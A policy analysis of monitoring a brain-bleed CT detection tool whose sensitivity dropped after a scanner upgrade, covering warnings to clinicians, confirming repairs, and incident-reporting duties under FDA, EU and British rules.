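> Since 3 March, the tool has missed 30 of 100 bleeds on these scanners at five hospitals. Its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to about 70% (probably between 60% and 78%). The problem affects emergency head CTs of adults. On other scanners, the tool still flags 90% of bleeds. False alarms have not increased. We are confident that the tool is missing more bleeds, because experts who had not seen its results confirmed the bleeds on the scans. The scanner upgrade is the likely cause, but we have not proved it. **Radiologists** should read unflagged scans from these scanners as soon and as carefully as they would without the tool, and continue to act on flags as usual. **AI leads** should arrange a second reading of all unflagged scans from these scanners since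 3 March, postpone software 5 if they have not installed it, and confirm today that they have received this warning. We will send an update by noon on 4 April, even if we have learned nothing new.

The radiologist's version of the warning, shown next to the result, need only read, "This tool is missing more bleeds on this scanner. Do not rule out a bleed because the tool has not flagged one." A message such as "model performance may vary due to drift" would be accurate but would not help the radiologist read the scan.

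The second reading matters because a warning protects only future patients. Some people scanned in March may have gone home with a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed, and the site has to find them and call them back.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

The published accounts of Assess-AI and FAMOS do not report whether a warning about a failing tool changed what clinicians did. Fang and colleagues only assumed that radiologists would act on their "less confidence" message. The field studies in PRECISE-AI could provide better evidence, because ARPA-H requires them to measure how the AI and the clinician perform together. However, ARPA-H excludes clinician education from the part of the programme on communication, so those studies may not show how much training adds.

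The closest evidence concerns alerts about patients, such as the sepsis alerts that the University of Michigan switched off because there were too many. Warnings about a tool should be much rarer, so alert fatigue may be less of a problem. But a radiologist may forget a warning within a few days of reading it, which is a reason to show it beside each affected result as well as in an email.

A centre can test whether its warnings work. Measuring overlooked bleeds directly would take about five months, because the five sites have about 30 unflagged bleeds a month and it would take roughly 150 to show that radiologists now overlook 15% of them instead of 23%. Within days, the centre can measure how long unflagged scans wait for a report. If the wait doesn't change after the warning, radiologists are probably still letting the tool set their priorities. The centre could also send two versions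 of a warning to randomly chosen sites and compare the results, as long as both versions contain the same instructions.

### Confirming recovery

A normal month after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because if the alarm was due to chance, the next month would probably have looked normal even without the repair.

The centre therefore has to reverse the burden of proof and require evidence that the tool is good again. If the true sensitivity is back at 90%, showing with 80% power that it is above 80% takes about 83 bleeds. Showing that it is above 85%, the lowest acceptable level in the written rule, takes about 280. The five sites would collect 83 bleeds in under four weeks and 280 in nearly three months.

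Testing the repaired tool on stored scans is much faster. The sites already have labelled scans of 100 bleeds from March and can run the tool on them overnight. If the developer used those scans to make the repair, the sites need different ones, because the tool would do unusually well on cases it was adjusted to fit. The test should also include scans without bleeding, to check that the tool doesn't find the bleeds it used to miss simply by flagging nearly every scan.

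*PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating all the tests from before the first deployment whenever someone changes a model, to check that nothing else got worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that each update should have a recorded version, a named approver and a plan for returning to the previous version. Repeating every test is probably excessive when only a threshold changes, but the sites should at least test the other scanners that use the same setting.

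When the tool passes, the centre should withdraw the warning as prominently as it issued it, and the sites should remove the message beside the results. Otherwise radiologists will keep distrusting a tool that works and pay less attention to the next warning.

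## Reporting degradation to regulators

Regulators have their own rules for reporting faults, separate from any warning to a tool's users. Most of these rules focus on incidents in which a device fails and harms a particular patient, or nearly does. But monitoring usually finds a statistical decline in performance, which may have no identified victim.

In the example from March, the tool missed 30 of 100 bleeds on the upgraded scanners, when about ten misses would have been normal. The upgrade therefore caused about 20 of the misses, but nobody can tell which ones. Most of the 30 patients probably came to no harm, because a radiologist also read their scans. If radiologists overlook 23% of the bleeds that the tool misses, about seven patients had a bleed that nobody noticed, compared with about two in a normal month. Even if the hospitals found all seven, they couldn't tell which five or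 so would have had their bleeds noticed without the upgrade.

The table shows how the main rules apply to such a decline.

| Rule | Does a decline with no known victim count? | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse event report | Possibly, as a malfunction | Manufacturer to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
| US report of a correction or removal | Only if the manufacturer acts to reduce a risk to health | Manufacturer to the FDA | 10 working days after the action starts |
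| EU serious incident report | Probably, if the decline might lead to death or serious harm | Manufacturer to the national authority | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and public health threats |
| EU trend report | Yes, if the rise in incidents is significant and could make the risks unacceptable | Manufacturer to the national authority | No fixed number of days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | For medical devices, only if it breaches fundamental rights | Manufacturer to the national authority | 15 days, but not yet in force for devices |
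| British serious incident and trend reports | Much as in the EU | Manufacturer to the MHRA | Much as in the EU |

An independent monitoring centre has no reporting duty under these rules. Its warning still matters legally, because most reporting deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The centre should therefore send the warning in writing and keep proof of the date.

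### Reports to the FDA

US manufacturers must report to the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim in the device's labelling.

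This definition gives the FDA a reasonable argument that a decline is reportable even if no patient is known to have been harmed. If the labelling gives a sensitivity of 90% and the tool finds only 70% of bleeds on a scanner it is supposed to support, it doesn't meet its specifications. But the manufacturer could reply that the 90% is one study's result and not a guarantee of the same performance everywhere. It could also argue that a tool with a known error rate is working as intended when it misses a bleed. The manufacturer decides these questions first, usually without anyone outside the company seeing the evidence.

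The rule for urgent reports fits monitoring better, though it still requires a reportable event. Manufacturers have five working days to report when such an event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, and the rule explicitly includes cases where they discover this need through trend analysis.

Hospitals have a narrower duty than manufacturers. They must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to report malfunctions. The rule slightly favors hospitals that don't check for harm, because a hospital that rereads past scans may find a death it has to report.

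The reporting form also makes a decline hard to describe. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that the form has categories for malfunction, injury or death but no place for details of risks specific to AI (AHA, 2025). It suggested adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients hospitals use the tool on. These would help, but the form would also need the total number of cases, because a count of 30 missed bleeds is hard to interpret without knowing that there were 100 bleeds in total.

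Manufacturers must separately report corrections and removals that they make to reduce a risk to health. A correction can be a software change, a new threshold or revised instructions, so a manufacturer may have to report its response to a decline in performance even if it did not have to report the decline itself. This duty applies only when the manufacturer acts, so one that sees its tool getting worse and does nothing has no correction to report.

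Under section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device after sale. It can do this for, among others, moderate- and high-risk devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. This is the FDA's most direct way to make a manufacturer measure accuracy, but it is slow. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and up to 15 months to start the study. A bad update could reach every hospital and be replaced before the study enrolled its first patient. Such an order better suits a long-term question, such as whether a cancer tool misses more tumours in one group of women.

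### Predetermined change control plans

When monitoring finds a fault, the manufacturer may need the FDA's permission for the repair unless a predetermined change control plan already covers it. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The plan covers a change to an approved device only if the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

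The FDA accepted such plans before Congress wrote them into law in 2022. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first ones to 2020.

For the brain-bleed tool, the main points of a plan could look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | A separate threshold for each version of the scanner's software, with no retraining |
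| Trigger | Sensitivity on one software version is more than five percentage points below baseline |
| Test data | At least 280 bleeds from that version, plus scans without bleeding, none of them used to choose the threshold |
| Pass mark | Evidence that sensitivity is above 85% and specificity above 90% |
| Notice | The manufacturer informs the affected sites before the change |
| If the test fails | The manufacturer restricts the tool on that scanner and asks the FDA about a larger change |

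A manufacturer could plan in this way for repairs like Kheiron's recalibration in Scotland, which used one threshold for each version of the mammography software. The plan would save time only if somebody was already collecting the test data. Five sites would need nearly three months to collect 280 bleeds, so change plans work best together with pooled monitoring.

A plan for updates doesn't require the manufacturer to inform the FDA of every decline in performance, and it doesn't cancel the duties described above. If the manufacturer uses a planned update to remove a danger to patients, it probably still has to report a correction.

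### What the FDA has done since its request for comment

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It was most interested in methods that hospitals already used on a large scale and could support with real-world evidence. The request covered sources of data, the balance between expert review and automated monitoring, and the obstacles hospitals had faced. The request proposed no policy, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

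In its reply on behalf of hospitals, the AHA asks that such a policy set standards for manufacturers that specify performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation, and a duty to keep users informed. It wants the FDA to scale monitoring to the risk of the device, from occasional revalidation to continuous surveillance, but to exempt clinical decision support tools that the law doesn't treat as medical devices. That exemption could mean that nobody has to monitor some influential software.

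The FDA has not yet turned the replies into binding rules. Its next major step was a discussion paper, published in August 2026, on devices that use generative AI, such as systems that draft reports or answer patients' questions (FDA, 2026). According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper contains 26 questions and suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of sampled outputs, and tracking of performance for signs of decline. The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should detect and respond to another company's updates to the language model inside its device.

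The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has offered this exchange in guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks some of the ideas for monitoring after sale may require new legal powers. Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years.

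*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the public sent hundreds of comments. On 1 October, while the comment period was still open, the FDA published its priorities for the year to September 2027. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists two documents on AI among them: a draft on generative AI and the final version of guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The FDA published the draft of the second document in January 2025. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its advice that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Guidance of this kind is not legally binding, so even the final version would not oblige every manufacturer to monitor.

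The contract with ECRI is the most concrete step so far. ECRI (2026) announced it formally on 3 December, two weeks after its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described it at a conference. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals for an advisory group until March 2027, analyse a year or more of data, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. Yesil describes the result as a nationwide system that monitors AI in real time. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker spoke more modestly of helping to develop a way to evaluate devices, and gave no timetable or contract value. The project is unlikely to warn hospitals about a failing tool in the near future.

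### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers degradation more clearly than US law does, because its definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance. An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. On a plain reading, a brain-bleed tool that has begun to miss three in ten bleeds meets the definition of a serious incident even if nobody has found an injured patient.

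The manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. If the manufacturer acts to prevent a serious incident by correcting devices already in use, it must also report that action and send users a safety notice.

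Article 88 of the regulation adds a duty, called trend reporting, that suits monitoring especially well. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose patients to unacceptable risks. They don't have to identify anyone who was harmed, but trend reporting has two weaknesses.

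The first is that the manufacturer chooses the statistical method, the period of observation and the expected frequency of incidents, and writes them into its surveillance plan. In March the tool missed 60 of 400 bleeds across all 20 sites. If the plan gives 10% as the expected miss rate, 60 misses are far more than the expected 40. If it gives 15%, 60 is the expected number and there is no trend to report. Anyone reviewing a manufacturer's plan should compare this figure with the performance advertised to hospitals.

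The other weakness is that manufacturers may undercount incidents. A manufacturer that relies on complaints might hear about only two of the 60 misses. It might also argue that a miss within the tool's normal error rate isn't an incident. Article 88 can therefore work well when the manufacturer receives pooled results from many sites, but it does little to ensure that anyone collects them.

Manufacturers must also summarise their surveillance in periodic safety reports, every year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for most others that need an outside assessment. These reports can reveal a slow decline in performance, but they come much too late to catch a sudden one.

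The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes most AI devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and allows it to combine this work with its existing surveillance. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system according to the instructions and to inform the manufacturer of risks. Together, the two articles come close to requiring the data flow needed for monitoring, but neither requires a central body to pool the data.

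Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents, but for medical devices it applies only to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the Medical Device Regulation already covers injuries. A general fall in sensitivity would not qualify, but a fall that affected only one ethnic group might if it amounted to unlawful discrimination.

The AI Act originally set these duties to begin for medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The duties do not yet apply under either date. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the device rules that would remove medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and extend the ordinary deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 30. A manufacturer should therefore base its reporting procedure on the Medical Device Regulation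 and treat the AI Act as a possible addition.

### Great Britain

New rules on post-market surveillance took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They resemble the EU's, with similar deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a duty to report trends. They also count erroneous diagnostic results as incidents, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that a missed bleed is part of the tool's normal error rate. Counting misses as incidents also gives manufacturers a better basis for detecting a trend.

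The rules still depend on the manufacturer finding out that its system has degraded. Clinicians can report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, but a clinician who sees one miss can't tell from it that misses have doubled.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the MHRA launched in September 2025, published final recommendations on 10 September 2026 that would go further. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission criticised existing approaches because they mostly suit products that change little and so need only one assessment. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) lists continuous monitoring in real use and safety information for the public among the recommendations. MLex's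 *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) also lists a staged rollout of new tools and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

A staged rollout would also give monitoring centres the comparison groups they need to recognise a bad version. Stronger enforcement powers would help ensure that manufacturers fulfil their duty to monitor, which has little effect if nobody checks.

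The minutes of the National AI Commission's third meeting list healthcare providers' capacity for post-market monitoring as a main topic, along with access to safety data, clinicians' liability and feedback to people who report incidents. Feedback matters because people are less likely to keep reporting if they never learn what came of their reports.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Accepting them doesn't create a legal duty, so manufacturers still work under the June 2025 rules. The MHRA is also developing the practical details. It held a workshop on predetermined change control plans in February 2026, and in October it launched the third phase of the AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods on real products.

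### Filing a report about a decline

Suppose hospitals in all three jurisdictions use the brain-bleed tool, and the centre's warning reaches the manufacturer on 1 April. The EU and British deadlines are 16 April if the decline counts as a serious incident, and the ordinary US deadline is 1 May if it counts as a malfunction. The manufacturer would be wise to report in all three jurisdictions by the earliest deadline, because regulators will compare what it told each of them.

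These deadlines are too short for a complete investigation, so the manufacturer should file what it knows and correct the report later. US rules make this easier because a report to the FDA is not an admission that the device caused harm.

The centre can make filing easier by sending the manufacturer a summary that contains:

- the tool's version, its threshold and the affected scanners
- the number of labelled cases and misses, before and after the decline began
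- the baseline and the confidence interval for current performance
- whether experts confirmed the labels without seeing the tool's output
- any patients whom a hospital knows to have come to harm
- what the sites have done so far.

The monitoring centre should send the regulator a copy of its degradation report if the sites' contracts allow this. PRECISE-AI plans to notify regulators directly, and any new monitoring centre should get the right to do so in writing before it starts. Otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether the regulator hears about a decline.

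### How well incident reporting works for AI

The FDA's database of adverse events contains very few useful reports about AI devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 90% of the reports, so the other 800 or so had fewer than 95 between them in 14 years. For comparison, one brain-bleed tool with 90% sensitivity, working normally at 20 hospitals, misses about 480 bleeds a year.

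Manufacturers didn't necessarily break the law 480 times a year, because most individual misses are neither malfunctions nor injuries, and the law doesn't require a report on each. But the number of reports contains almost no information about a tool's accuracy. A tool with no reports may work perfectly, or its users may not have noticed the errors.

Existing reports are often too vague to use. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI itself, while 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Babic and colleagues criticise the database because information is missing and it has no suitable way to record drift. They consider either improving it or replacing it with a different system for AI.

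Recalls contain somewhat more information about performance. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, which accounted for 109 recalls (60%). About 43% of recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. Manufacturers therefore discover serious errors after sale, often early, which supports close monitoring in the first year. But the lack of a recall for the other 890 devices does not show that they work, because a manufacturer can recall a device only for a fault that somebody has found.

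Hospital staff seem to notice more problems than reach the FDA. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes an ECRI survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported consequences such as an error reaching a patient. The survey is small, and people who have seen an error may be more likely to answer. Even so, about 40 respondents suspected an error in one year, which is a lot compared with the number of reports in the FDA's database.

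ECRI now accepts reports of AI errors and near misses through its own reporting network. It investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who sent them, which should encourage more reports. The FDA's advisers had already suggested a central database of errors for generative AI devices in 2024, according to RAPS. Such a database would be valuable for unusual failures that no statistical test looks for, such as a result attached to the wrong patient. But it would not show whether a tool's performance was declining, because nobody would know how many cases the tool had handled correctly.

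### Should central monitoring be mandatory?

The poor record of incident reporting is the main reason to consider a legal duty to monitor. Voluntary monitoring would also be likely to attract the hospitals with the most staff and the best data, so it would provide the least information about the hospitals where a failure is most likely to go unnoticed.

Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* supports monitoring, although it also warns against excessive regulation. It argues that review before sale can't be enough because many AI devices behave unpredictably in ways that appear only after deployment. It proposes cheap, targeted surveillance. The disagreement is therefore more about who should pay for monitoring, which tools it should cover, and what should happen to the results than about whether anyone should monitor.

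Hospitals fear that they would bear most of the cost of monitoring. The AHA writes that some rural and other small hospitals lack the staff for continuous measurement, and that many of them have therefore not adopted AI. Requiring each hospital to run its own tests could widen this gap in adoption. It would also be nearly useless, because a site with 20 bleeds a month needs more than a year to detect a five-point fall. It makes more sense to require manufacturers to pay for pooled monitoring. They would pass on some of the cost, but hospitals with few patients would no longer need their own statisticians. ACR's fees suggest that the registry need not be expensive.

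Monitoring creates a record of who knew about a fault and when. If a hospital receives a warning and keeps using the tool unchanged, an injured patient's lawyer will want to see that warning. The risk of liability may discourage hospitals from joining voluntarily, which is an argument for a mandate that applies to everyone. US law protects much of what hospitals send to patient safety organisations from use in court, but it probably wouldn't protect information that they must report by law. Lawmakers could protect honest reports while leaving hospitals and manufacturers liable for ignoring a warning.

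Manufacturers may object to publishing results because rivals could use them against them, especially if their tools serve sicker patients. Hospitals have the same concern about rankings, and small counts can identify patients. These are good reasons not to publish raw tables by site, but weaker reasons to hide a product's national performance from the hospitals that might buy it. A regulator could publish each product's results by version, with the number of cases, the confidence interval and an adjustment for the types of patient, while each site saw its own results privately.

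Regulators could not read a report on every alarm. Yesil puts the number of AI devices with FDA authorisation at more than 1,600. If each were used at 50 sites, and each site had its own chart with the loosest limit discussed earlier, there would be about 27 false alarms per product a year, or 43,000 in total. Pooled charts with a strict limit would produce about 700 a year, which is still too many to investigate properly. The duty to report should therefore begin only after the monitoring centre has ruled out broken data feeds and bad labels. The law could also set a deadline for reporting unexplained alarms, so that the centre does not keep checking indefinitely.

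The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules badly calibrated in either direction could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. If every small product needed a national monitoring system before its first sale, some manufacturers would give up, and patients would lose tools that work.

Monitoring could also shorten the wait for clearance. The AHA suggests that manufacturers with detailed monitoring plans should be able to get several uses of a tool cleared with fewer applications. The FDA's question about accepting more uncertainty before sale follows the same reasoning. Trading lighter review before sale for closer monitoring afterwards is reasonable when a tool has many cases and their true diagnoses are soon known. With 400 bleeds a month, a centre would usually detect a large fall in sensitivity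 within a couple of weeks. The trade is a bad one for a rare cancer, because reliable evidence of failure might take years to arrive and patients would bear the risk in the meantime.

A mandate should therefore start with tools that many hospitals use, whose errors can kill or disable patients, and whose labels arrive within days. Brain-bleed detection qualifies, while a tool that measures bone density can wait. The manufacturer should pay, an independent operator should run the tests, and hospitals should have to supply only data that their systems already record. For tools with too few cases, regulators should require stronger evidence before sale, because a legal duty to monitor can't increase the number of cases.
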